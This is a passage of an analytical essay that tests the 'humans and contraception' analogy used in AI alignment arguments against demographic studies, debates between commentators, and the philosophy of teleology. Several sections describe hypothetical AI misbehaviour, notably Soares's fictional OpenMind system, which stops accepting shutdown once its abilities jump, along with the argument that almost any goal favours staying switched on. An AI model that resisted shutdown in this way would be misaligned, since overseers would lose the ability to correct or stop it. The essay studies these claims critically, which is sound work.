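The best-known statements of the third conclusion are in two pieces from 2022. In point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI's abilities may grow quickly and that many of the conditions keeping it aligned may then fail at about the same time. He cites human history as evidence. In his account, people broke with inclusive fitness when a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly by the standards of natural selection. This was after they took up farming, which came about 40,000 years into a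 50,000-year rise. People also began to reflect on themselves more, and culture shaped them more. As a result, "lots and lots of assumptions underlying our alignment" failed together.

The next point in the list, point 16, uses the same history to support the first conclusion, that training hard on an exact criterion does not make that criterion the system's internal goal. Yudkowsky thinks this alone defeats any plan that assumes otherwise. Someone who cites *AGI Ruin* on contraception should say which point they mean, because a listener could accept point 16 and reject point 15.

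In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls the human case "the central analogy" for the sharp left turn, Soares's name for the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise suddenly to new domains while its good behaviour does not. Soares tells much the same story as *Thou Art Godshatter*. The descendants of apes became able to reason about inclusive fitness, but they still did not eat or have sex for its sake, and they invented condoms.

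Soares illustrates this with a fictional AI company, OpenMind, that trains a system in many games and simulations. The system learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral questions, and its developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply. Its training not to fool itself about bad news still works, but its training to accept being shut down fails.

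To extend the analogy from apes to OpenMind, Soares and Yudkowsky need to explain why abilities would carry over to new situations when good behaviour would not. Soares compares ability to a well that systems slide into. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system trained on enough of them will pick up skills that work almost anywhere. But those skills can serve nearly any goal, and no similar well draws a system towards the goal its developers intended. In points 21 and 22 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, while a wrong goal that fits every training example does not get corrected in this way.

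Soares's argument also requires that a system's growing ability weaken the good behaviour that training did produce. Soares reasons that a system with almost any goal can better achieve it by staying switched on, and that a more capable system is more likely to notice this. Its trained habit of accepting shutdown then conflicts with its plans.

Contraception offers little support for that last step. Like the sweetness-seeker, people kept their desires as they became more capable, and new technology changed what those desires led to. The human case is therefore evidence that greater ability can expose an existing mismatch, but not that a system which really had the intended goal would lose it.

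Soares concedes that people can foresee such problems and adjust training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had, but is not hopeful about current proposals. Soares also warns against taking comfort from an AI's good answers to moral questions. Chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to expect chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence to be more willing than enhanced squirrels to replace their hunger with calculations about fitness. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. Soares can't say in advance which levels, which makes the prediction hard to test. Soares admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt the prediction now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

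Other researchers reject the central premise. Quintin Pope, for example, argues that the human leap had causes that ordinary AI training lacks. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes presents the case that abilities generalise further than alignment, then the case for the reverse. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether the AI acts on its own or under close supervision, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Anyone who uses the analogy to argue for the third conclusion should therefore say how much supervision they have in mind, since the story of contraception doesn't cover this.

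### What one historical case can support

A single case is enough to refute a universal claim. If someone believes that strong selection for one thing must produce minds that pursue it, humans are a counterexample, and further counterexamples would add little.

A single case is much weaker evidence of how often something happens than of whether it can happen. Suppose someone considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After one trial that ends in failure, they should put the chance of failure next time at two in three, but they should still think there is a one in four chance that such processes fail less than half the time. The billions of people who don't try to maximise their fitness add little evidence, because they all come from the same evolutionary history. The calculation also assumes that training an AI is another trial of the same kind, which critics of the analogy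 dispute.

Yudkowsky argues that an example's relevance matters more than the number of examples. In *AGI Ruin*, he calls human evolution "our one data point" and suspects that people who dismiss it are relying on examples in which no general intelligence emerged. This is a fair reason to take the case seriously, but one case can't reliably show how often training produces unintended goals. The argument was also stronger in 2022, when *AGI Ruin* was published, because developers have since trained many broadly capable AI systems whose behaviour researchers can study directly.

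People disagree even about whether this one case was a failure. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is a dialogue between two writers, TechneMarke and Jacob. Jacob looks at the whole species and calls the result a success for alignment because humans have become so numerous. TechneMarke looks at individuals, many of whom could have more children than they choose to. By the end, TechneMarke doubts that evolution has goals anyone could be misaligned with, and defends the more modest claim that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced a creature that ended up trying to do another. That claim is enough to support the first conclusion, whether one looks at the species or at individuals.

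The choice between individuals and species matters more for the third conclusion. Jacob's optimism relies on large populations, in which the odd preferences of individuals tend to average out, and on a future with many AI systems. If the first very powerful AI took over the world alone, Jacob says, the right comparison would be a single medieval person who suddenly gained magical powers. Jacob estimates a 50% to 90% chance that such a person would leave a world that still scored reasonably well on inclusive fitness, and accepts that the same odds for an AI would mean a high risk of catastrophe.

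## Checking the human facts: family size, diet and population growth

People seem to have first wanted smaller families and then used whatever methods of birth control they had. Historical records and several large field studies fit this order better than the popular story, in which people had children because they wanted sex, until contraception separated the two. If the popular story is right, birth rates should have stayed high until effective contraceptives arrived and then fallen wherever people could get them.

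### Small families before the pill

Birth rates in Europe had been falling for generations when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. In most European countries, the decline from more than five children per mother to fewer than three ran from the later nineteenth century to about 1970, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. Estonia's decline began especially early, with people born in the 1830s and 1840s (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025, *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*). Estonians born in the late 1890s averaged close to two children each, and by the late 1920s the country's fertility was too low to replace its population.

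European birth rates were often moderate even earlier. Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, compared Europe around 1800 with developing countries in 1990. The European countries had about 31 births a year per 1,000 people, while the low-income countries, excluding China and India, had 38, even though modern contraceptives existed by then. The comparison is rough because a population with more young adults has more births per 1,000 people even if couples have the same number of children.

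Pritchett attributes part of the European figure to late marriage, which reduces births mainly by delaying sex. But married couples could also limit themselves to two children without the pill, by using withdrawal, abstinence or rubber condoms, which were on sale from the mid-nineteenth century. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes contraception as part of a burst of technology that broke the link between human behaviour and inclusive fitness. The Estonian record suggests that this account overstates the role of modern devices.

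### What happens when contraception becomes free

Pritchett used surveys from several dozen developing countries to ask whether women in high-fertility countries lacked contraception or wanted more children. Pritchett compared the number of children women said they wanted with each country's total fertility rate. That rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had children at the rate that women of that age currently do.

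Differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90% of the differences in actual fertility, and each extra child women wanted went with roughly one extra birth. In Cameroon in 1978, for example, the total fertility rate was 6.4 and desired fertility was 6.1. In Sri Lanka in 1987, the figures were 2.6 and 2.2.

A mother may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that she didn't want one of her children, which would make desired and actual numbers match too well. Pritchett therefore also used women's answers about whether they wanted more children in future, and the result hardly changed. In the seventeen countries with complete surveys from two different years, actual fertility fell between surveys by an average of 1.08 births per woman and desired fertility by 1.32. The gap between actual and desired fertility widened in eleven of these countries, though it should have narrowed if better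 access to contraception had driven the decline.

Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994) replied in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreeing that social and economic change was a very important cause of falling fertility but rejecting the conclusion that family planning programmes had only a small effect. Comparisons between countries can't settle the disagreement, because countries that differ in their contraceptive services also differ in many other ways.

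A randomised trial avoids that problem. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, describes the design in its summary, *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*. The researchers chose 50 of 100 health centres at random. Married women near those centres got vouchers that covered the full cost of contraception for three years, and women near the other 50 got a 10% discount.

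Seventy percent of the women accepted the subsidy, but free contraception did not lower their birth rate. The trial was large enough for Dupas and colleagues to rule out even modest effects. Births did not fall even among women who had said beforehand that they couldn't afford contraceptives. Some participants also watched a film or attended a debate about family size, or learned that child deaths in their region had fallen, but this made no difference either.

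The women's own plans may explain the result. On average, the women were 28 and had been pregnant 3.5 times, and about 92% wanted more children. Many wanted six. Nearly a third were already using modern contraception. Three years is only part of a woman's reproductive life, so the trial can't show how free contraception would affect the number of children she eventually has. But it is strong evidence that price wasn't keeping births high.

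### The contrary evidence from Matlab

The best evidence that contraceptive services can reduce births comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. Every two weeks, starting in October 1977, project workers in about half of the villages visited every married woman who could become pregnant. The workers were usually respected, educated women from the same village who used contraception themselves. They discussed family planning and offered pills, condoms, injections and intrauterine devices. The other villages had only the usual government services.

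Within 18 months, contraceptive use in the project villages rose from 7% to 33%. Pritchett reports that by 1980 the total fertility rate was 5.1 in these villages and 6.7 in the others. Lam (2021), in *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women’s health*, describes a later study that followed the women for 35 years. Those in the project area had 0.5 to 0.7 fewer births each, depending on their age when the project began.

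The villages that received the visits formed one continuous area, so the project was not a randomised trial, but the two groups were similar at the start on the main social and economic measures. The project also provided health care for mothers and children, which may have affected how many children couples wanted by helping more children survive.

Pritchett accepted that the project reduced births but argued that it did much more than make contraception available. Most women in Matlab observed purdah, which restricted their movements outside the home, and many expected their husbands or others to disapprove of contraception. The visits reduced both obstacles, but preventing one birth cost $180, or 120% of Bangladesh's annual income per person. An earlier project in Matlab, which began in 1975, only delivered free pills and condoms to people's doors. In its second year, fertility was 1.8%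 higher in the villages that received them than in those that did not.

Fertility in the two parts of Matlab later converged. Between 1979 and 2005, it fell from 4.9 to 2.7 in the project area and from 6.9 to 2.8 in the government area, according to *Causes of Maternal Mortality Decline in Matlab, Bangladesh*. Contraceptive use still differed widely in 2005, at 71% in the project area and 47% in the government area, as *Comprehensive review of the evidence* reports. The intensive service seems to have brought forward a decline that would have happened anyway. *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* gives contraception more credit for the national decline, attributing most of it to the country's family planning programme, which had started in the 1960s and also served the government area.

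### Wanting children, but not many

On this evidence, people fall short of maximizing their fitness mainly because of how many children they want. Contraception is one way to act on that preference, and a good family planning service helps people who already want smaller families but face obstacles. Couples who want six children will often have them even if contraception is free.

The Burkina Faso trial also contradicts the simplest version of the analogy, in which people want sex, and children are a side effect. The women could get contraception for free, and they went on having children because they wanted them. A desire for children is much closer to reproductive success than a taste for sugar is, but it is still a proxy, because a couple who want two children will usually stop at two even if they could raise five.

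Many people choose to have fewer children than they could raise, and contraception makes this easy. It is less accurate to say that people want sex rather than children, or that the pill caused family sizes to fall.

### Whether small families pay off later

Having few children might still lead to many descendants. Suppose one couple has two children, who each raise three children, and another couple has four children, who each raise one. The first couple has six grandchildren and the second has four. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where quality means the offspring's ability to survive and reproduce. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence of this trade-off in Finnish church records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

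If the same trade-off explains small families today, people who use contraception may be doing well in evolutionary terms. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with records of 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009.

Growing up in a small family brought social advantages. People whose parents had one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those whose parents had seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. These benefits were greatest when the parents already had high status. They weakened over time but were often still visible among the children and grandchildren of the people born in Uppsala.

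The advantages did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young in the first generation, but in later generations a small ancestral family did not improve survival, marriage or fertility. Goodman and colleagues also found that the Uppsala people who had more children themselves had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, in a nearly linear relationship. There was no sign of the pattern the trade-off predicts, in which people with a middling number of children do best. The average was 1.7 children, far below the number that would have produced the most descendants.

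Counting descendants in 2009 can favour families that have children young, because their later generations arrive sooner, so Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied that by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.5 more children added ¼ × 1.5 = 0.375. The total rose with the original person's number of children in the same way, with a correlation of 0.84.

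The study covers one generation from one part of Sweden, and it assumes that birth and death rates will stay as they were in 2009. It also counts only direct descendants, so it leaves out help given to nieces and nephews, which inclusive fitness would include. But aunts and uncles would have to help a great deal to close a gap this large, and the result agrees with shorter studies in other wealthy countries. Having a small family in these countries probably doesn't help people pass on more of their genes in the long run.

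### Status as a proxy

The Swedish results fit a theory by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, which Goodman and colleagues discuss. According to the theory, people evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance these goals against having more children, because wealth and status used to lead to more surviving children. In a modern economy, parents can keep improving a child's prospects by spending more on education, so they have fewer children and invest more in each.

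Historical records support the first part of the theory. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that, among about 15,000 English men who left wills between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, the richest had nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. As many countries industrialised, the relationship between income and number of children reversed.

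This is a good human example of a misleading proxy. Parents who have fewer children so that they can pay for university are competently pursuing status for their children, and they leave fewer descendants as a result. The example also doesn't imply that people who act against their fitness are giving in to temptation. However, the theory is not settled. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* has a table of evolutionary explanations for low fertility, which lists Kaplan's separately from the one that AI writers usually give. In that explanation, modern contraception separates sex from reproduction, and human psychology has not yet adapted.

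Status still helps some people have more children. Meitern and Hõrak studied Estonians born between 1925 and 1977 and found that men with a university-level education had more children than other men, among those born since the 1950s. Women with only primary education had the most children of any women throughout the period. The Estonian register sometimes omits fathers, perhaps especially poorly educated ones, so the pattern among men may be weaker than it looks.

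### Selection on family size today

The same study shows that natural selection can still act on people who live with modern contraception. Meitern and Hõrak divided each person's number of children by the average for people of the same sex and birth year, and measured how this ratio changed with the age at which the person first became a parent. Among women with primary education, the slope was −0.30, so having a first child one standard deviation later went with a drop in the number of children equal to about 30% of the average. Among women with a university-level education, the slope was −0.14.

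Such differences change the next generation's genes only if the trait is partly heritable. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* (Gao, 2024) reviews studies of hundreds of thousands of people born from the 1950s to the 1970s, which linked dozens of regions of the genome to number of children. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports that one search, covering 785,604 Europeans, found 43 regions associated with number of children or childlessness. Many of these regions are also associated with traits such as age at puberty, first birth and menopause.

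Gao notes that traits closely tied to fitness tend to have low heritability, so genes probably explain only a small part of why some people have more children than others. Even so, natural selection still acts on humans despite contraception. How fast it could change people's desires is a separate question, and evolution and AI training differ greatly on this point.

### Sugar and sweeteners

Sucralose does separate sweetness from energy, because it activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar but supplies almost no calories. The evidence that modern sweet food leads people to have fewer descendants is much weaker. Obesity can disrupt ovulation and delay conception, so sugar could plausibly lower fertility. But many diseases associated with a poor diet, such as heart disease, mostly appear after people have had their children. Estonian women were also having about two children each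 long before fast food.

Comparing people's weight with their number of children can mislead as well. In Matlab, women in the project area had fewer births than those in the comparison area, and Lam reports that more of them became overweight. A survey there might find that heavier women had fewer children, even though the family planning service had reduced the births. Sugar is useful for explaining what a proxy is, but speakers shouldn't claim that it has reduced anyone's number of descendants.

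### Eight billion people as a success

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that anything went wrong. Jacob Cannell, who co-wrote *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, does so in the essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He sets the expected success of a typical great ape species at 1 and scores humans at more than 10,000. This is about right if success is measured by the number of individuals, since there are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

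In the dialogue, Cannell scores the state of the world in two ways, by how well it satisfies human desires and by how successful humans are in evolutionary terms. For about 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world to satisfy their desires, and the evolutionary score has risen enormously. Cannell concludes that any mismatch between the two has done little damage overall. On this view, people who object that humans don't consciously think about fitness are criticising a detail of a design that works.

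Cannell also points out that no one has found traces of earlier species that became intelligent and then died out, such as ruined cities built by ancient relatives of the elephant. Such traces might exist if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing.

This is weak evidence, because humans may be the first species on Earth to develop advanced technology, in which case there would be no ruins however dangerous intelligence was. One commenter on the essay lists the lack of earlier intelligent species as one of three possible explanations. The other two are that intelligent species rarely lose interest in reproducing and that they soon leave biology behind altogether. Cannell also acknowledges a selection effect, since only members of a surviving species can ask the question.

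#### Numbers and shares

Several commenters object that population size is the wrong measure of success. One describes a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, although each copy slightly lowers reproduction across the whole species. For example, suppose carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the average falls from 2.2 surviving children per couple when nobody has the gene to 1.9 when everybody does. The gene will spread to the whole population, and the population will then shrink.

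Natural selection within a species depends on which variants leave more copies, so a growing population doesn't by itself show that any particular person is reproducing successfully relative to others. If most couples have four surviving children and one couple has two, that couple has replaced itself, but its share of the next generation is half that of most couples. Cannell replies that groups and species also compete, and that this competition selects against genes that harm the group or species. The commenter accepts that this happens but thinks selection within species did far more to shape humans.

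#### What people do with their opportunities

TekhneMakre, the other writer in the dialogue, cites men's lack of interest in donating sperm, as Symons does, and adds that many couples who could raise another child take care not to have one. TekhneMakre also feels revulsion at the idea of a future humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, although this would be an excellent result if success were measured in gene copies.

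Cannell answers that some people do pursue reproduction single-mindedly. Some men go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation, for little or no money, and a few have committed serious crimes to do it. Nobles have long cared about their bloodlines, and "be fruitful and multiply" is an ancient instruction. TekhneMakre accepts a few examples, including the most prolific donors and probably women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but considers them very rare. Cannell also cites Elon Musk, who has many children and no obvious conscious plan to maximise fitness, but TekhneMakre asks how many more Musk could have had by donating sperm.

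The two writers judge human success against different baselines. Cannell's is extinction, and humans have clearly done better than that. TekhneMakre's is how well humans could have done if they had been trying, and the Swedish study suggests that most people in wealthy countries fall far short of it.

TekhneMakre also argues that population growth may be a by-product of technology, which people develop for many reasons. Technology gives them power over their surroundings, and for a time this results in more copies of their genes. The demographic record fits this fairly well. Populations grew rapidly because better food, sanitation and medicine kept more people alive, and as more children survived, couples generally went on to have fewer. But parents want their children to live, so part of the growth came from a desire that closely matches fitness.

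#### What happens later

TekhneMakre expects the mismatch to grow much larger as people gain more control over their future. Many people already hope for things that have nothing to do with copying DNA, and some would like to move their minds onto computers. Cannell considers it circular to use a predicted failure as evidence that alignment is hard, and counts only what has happened so far. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated intentions are evidence available today. In the comments on the essay, Cannell said he hoped for some eventual separation from biological reproduction, and a commenter answered that this hope was a case of misalignment with evolution.

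Another commenter on the essay points out that the record so far can't settle this, because it fits a process that favours copies of DNA molecules and one that favours copies of the same information in any form equally well. If people moved into computer simulations, this could be a total failure by the first measure and a great success by the second. The commenter agrees with Cannell that humans today are far from a catastrophic failure, but leaves open whether that will last and doubts that evolution resembles AI training closely enough for the answer to matter much.

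### How the measure changes the verdict

| Measure | What has happened | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | There are more than eight billion people, over 10,000 times the number of any other great ape species | A great success |
| Growth | Fertility has fallen from about 5 births per woman in 1970 to 2.3 in 2025 | A success that is slowing down |
| Individual results | Swedes with more children had more later descendants, but the average was 1.7 children | Most people did much less well than they could have |
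| Individual motives | Most people want a limited number of children, and few men donate sperm | People pursue something other than fitness |

The world fertility figures in the table are from J-PAL. Fertility fell more steeply in many countries than in the world as a whole. According to United Nations estimates cited by Lam, Bangladesh's fertility fell from 6.9 births per woman in 1970 to 2.0 in 2019. Over the same period, China's fell from 5.7 to 1.7 and Brazil's from 5.0 to 1.7. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, or more where many children die.

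The analogy's basic claim is that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. That claim is about motives, so Cannell's population figures don't refute it. But people who worry about AI also care about results, and on that point the figures are a fair reply to anyone who says that human evolution ended in disaster. They show that a creature can pursue proxies for a long time and still do very well by the original measure.

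Cannell's standard for failure is also very lenient. In the comments, Cannell says that misalignment that doesn't lead to extinction is not an alignment failure. By that rule, an AI that left billions of people alive but took away their control over their future would presumably count as aligned.

Population size also responds slowly to changes in how many children people want. A population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after couples start having two children or fewer. World population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1%. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then start to fall. If that is right, someone who judged humans' evolutionary success by population size alone would see it increase for another half century, although the desire for small families that eventually reverses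 the growth is already widespread.

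## Describing natural selection without giving it intentions

Natural selection has no mind, so it doesn't intend any result. Calling eight billion people a success, or a childless couple a failure, suggests that somebody hoped for one. People who use the contraception analogy often go further and say that evolution "wanted" people to reproduce. This is literally false, but it is shorthand for the fact that, among our ancestors, people with certain heritable traits left more surviving offspring than people without them, so those traits became common.

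Teleology means explaining something by a purpose or an intended end. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* illustrates it with two explanations of why the coronavirus spread around the world. One is that too many people failed to keep their distance or wear masks, and the other is that the virus spread so that it could replicate and survive. The second is teleological because it explains the spread by something that had yet to happen rather than by causes that came before it. "Evolution wanted us to reproduce" has the same fault, because it explains people's desires by the children they were going to have.

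### When talk of purposes is legitimate

Biologists often say what a trait is for without believing that anyone planned it. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that such explanations are sound if the trait was selected for that effect. Suppose birds in a brown habitat ate the green beetles while brown ones survived and reproduced, until only brown beetles were left. Concealment is then part of the reason the brown colour is there, so a biologist can fairly say that the beetles are brown in order to be hard to see. It would be wrong to say that Nature turned the beetles brown in order to hide them, or that they turned brown because they needed to hide.

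By this standard, "people like sweet things in order to find energy-rich food" is acceptable shorthand. "People evolved a sweet tooth because they needed energy" is unacceptable, because needing a trait doesn't produce it. "People like sweet things in order to have descendants" is risky even if the evolutionary history supports it, because listeners may think it describes people's motives for eating.

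In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*, which helps describe what selection favoured. He describes a toy containing balls of several sizes and a series of levels whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through and their colour made no difference.

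Human evolution involved selection *of* people who left many descendants, which is true by definition, and selection *for* the properties that caused them to do so, such as enjoying ripe fruit, desiring sex and looking after babies. A desire to maximise inclusive fitness could have been one of these properties if some of our ancestors had felt it and left more offspring because of it, but they didn't have the concept. "Evolution selected us for reproductive success" makes reproductive success sound like another of these properties, so a listener may expect people to desire it.

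The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha asks in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) when it makes sense to describe the products of evolution as agents with goals. A biologist might say that a bird is trying to raise as many chicks as it can. Okasha thinks this can be justified if the bird's traits all contribute to the same end. He is much more sceptical of treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between variants, partly because selection doesn't reliably make a population fitter.

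It can be useful to say that a squirrel's hoarding serves its survival, but saying that evolution wanted squirrels to survive adds nothing. For modern humans, "the goal of a human being is to reproduce" is misleading even as a figure of speech, because not all of their traits contribute to reproduction. A couple may, for example, put their careers and friendships ahead of a third child.

### How easily people accept false purposes

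Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were good or bad explanations of why things happen. Some had about three seconds for each statement, others had a little longer, and the rest had no time limit. Students under time pressure accepted more scientifically unwarranted explanations based on purpose than the others did, but made no more mistakes on control statements.

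Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) gave a similar test to physical scientists at top-ranked American universities. The scientists also accepted more sentences such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" when they had to answer quickly. They accepted fewer overall than undergraduates or other adults their age, but didn't differ from humanities scholars. This suggests that a long education weakens the tendency, whether or not the education is in science.

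Kelemen and colleagues concluded that people have an underlying preference for teleological explanations, meaning those based on purpose, which they suppress when they have time to think. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022) dispute this in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* In two large online studies, they found that the usual rules for excluding participants left groups that differed in important ways, and that a greater willingness to accept false explanations in general could explain the effect of time pressure. *Means to an end*, a more recent paper on moral judgement, again found that hurried people accepted more teleological misconceptions, but this doesn't resolve the dispute over what that result means.

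Both sides agree that educated people are more likely to accept false explanations that appeal to purpose when they are in a hurry. For someone giving a talk, this matters more than the disagreement, because listeners can't stop the speaker to think about each sentence. They may also find these explanations hard to give up later. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* cites a claim that stories about agents and their plans are so satisfying that people become reluctant to settle for other explanations.

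The habit also seems to hinder learning. Barnes, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Teleological reasoning, not acceptance of evolution, impacts students’ ability to learn*, surveyed undergraduates before and after a semester-long course in evolutionary medicine. Students who relied more on teleological reasoning learned less about natural selection, but accepting evolution did not predict how much they learned. The results come from only two runs of the course, according to EvMedReview, a website about evolutionary medicine, and a correlation can't show that the reasoning caused the poor learning. Still, they suggest that speakers shouldn't assume an audience will avoid the error just because it accepts evolution.

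### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours each of them. Sotala therefore thinks it is wrong to say that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness, even if this doesn't imply that evolution wanted anything.

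The essay works through an example in which a breeder prefers pale moths. One gene affects colour, and it has a light variant and a dark variant. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder thinks that all 36 of the lightest moths look pale enough to breed, along with 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of the darkest. If each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets

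- light copies: (36 × 100) + (36 × 50) = 5,400
- dark copies: (36 × 50) + (8 × 100) = 2,600

The fitness of the light variant is therefore 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The light variant's share of all copies rises from 60% to 67.5%. The fitness figures describe how much the breeding favoured each variant, but the breeder looked only at the moths' colour, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness. The arithmetic is the same if hungry birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths survive.

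In the wild, the colour that best helps an animal survive can change. Pale peppered moths were common in England until factory soot blackened the places where they rested. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see and became more common, and pale ones returned when the air got cleaner. Selection favoured pale wings, then dark wings, then pale wings again, and saying only that it raised the moths' fitness throughout would hide these changes.

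Sometimes a trait's spread reverses the selection for it. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their rivals and spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it reproduce faster. When the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. Eventually, few bacteria are protected, so toxin-makers can invade again and the cycle repeats.

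Selection can lower a population's average fitness. If a few bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. But when every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit, so the average plant leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

The philosophy paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) considers four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. But Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, notes that some definitions of selection in the literature depend on differences in fitness and others on a trait's causal effects. Calling fitness the thing selection favours is imprecise, but it isn't a beginner's mistake.

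#### Sotala's case about humans and AI

Sotala also denies that people have abandoned what selection favoured in them. In this account, people evolved several desires, including desires for sex, children and the safety of children, and also evolved to weigh them differently in different circumstances. Farmers, whose children can work, tend to have larger families than foragers, who have to carry their children and feed them for many years.

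Foragers could limit their families without modern contraception because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. Anthropologists studying the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, recorded 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that the desire for sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children and that people have always weighed children against other things. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people still had or wanted children.

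One commenter objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy, and Sotala agreed that the two aren't equivalent. A more serious problem is that a forager who can carry only one small child may raise more children in total by having them further apart. Small families could have increased foragers' fitness, while the Swedish records suggest that they reduce it in a wealthy country. People can therefore weigh their desires in the same way in both settings, with very different effects on fitness.

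Sotala draws a hopeful conclusion about AI because developers can keep the training criterion constant, whereas the criterion in natural selection changes. Training an AI to care about human values would then be more like selecting people to care about their children than like selecting for fitness in general. Most people still care about their children despite humanity's new abilities. On this view, human history is weak evidence that an AI's good behaviour will survive an increase in its abilities. Sotala adds that such analogies can't support strong claims in either direction.

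#### The reply that reinforcement learning has moving targets too

In a long reply posted under the essay, a commenter accepts most of its biology and agrees that "inclusive fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but denies that a changing target separates evolution from AI training. AlphaGo, which learned to beat the best human players at the board game Go, trained partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that won games against weak early versions would stop earning rewards once later versions learned to defend against it. When several systems compete in reinforcement learning, the favoured behaviour can change as it did for the moths.

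The reply also points out that selection each time favoured the colour that helped moths survive and reproduce, so the colours didn't change at random. A breeder can pick a colour and then arrange for moths of that colour to have more offspring, but in nature the surroundings determined which colour did better. So reproductive success describes what natural selection favoured over the long run better than any particular colour does.

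Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, even though the best tactics changed. The bacteria are more like a system rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. Another commenter suggested that this depends on how one describes the trait. An animal that grows long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat has one trait that selection can favour in both climates. In principle, fitness could be written out as an enormous list of such rules. No animal follows all of these rules, because a brain that could do so would need too much energy to grow and maintain, so animals end up with simpler traits that work in the conditions they meet. The commenter expected that a system trained on human values would similarly learn the simplest thing that matches those values on the training examples.

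The reply's main point is that the argument about inner misalignment needs only that selection favoured certain desires because of their effects, and that people kept those desires when the effects changed. It doesn't need a fixed target. Sotala accepted this and, after the exchange, distinguished a weak version of the argument from a strong one. In the weak version, a trained system's behaviour may drift some unknown distance from what its developers intended. In the strong version, human history gives good reason to expect the behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. Sotala objected only to the strong version. The respondent thought the weak version was the whole argument and was already enough to cause concern.

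Given Sotala's account of the biology, speakers should stop suggesting that humans once had fitness as a goal and then lost it. The example of the invented sweetness-seeker doesn't depend on that suggestion, because the sweetness-seeker wanted sweetness, not descendants, from the start. Sotala's hopeful conclusion is less secure, because a constant criterion can still reward several different goals equally. For example, the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place was rewarded for the same thing throughout training.

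### Misreadings that the wording invites

Natural selection has no intentions, so no one's plan failed when birth rates fell. Some gene variants simply became less common than they would have been if people had had more children. Saying that evolution "failed to align" humans may lead listeners to picture a disappointed designer and expect a lesson about badly worded instructions, which contraception can't illustrate.

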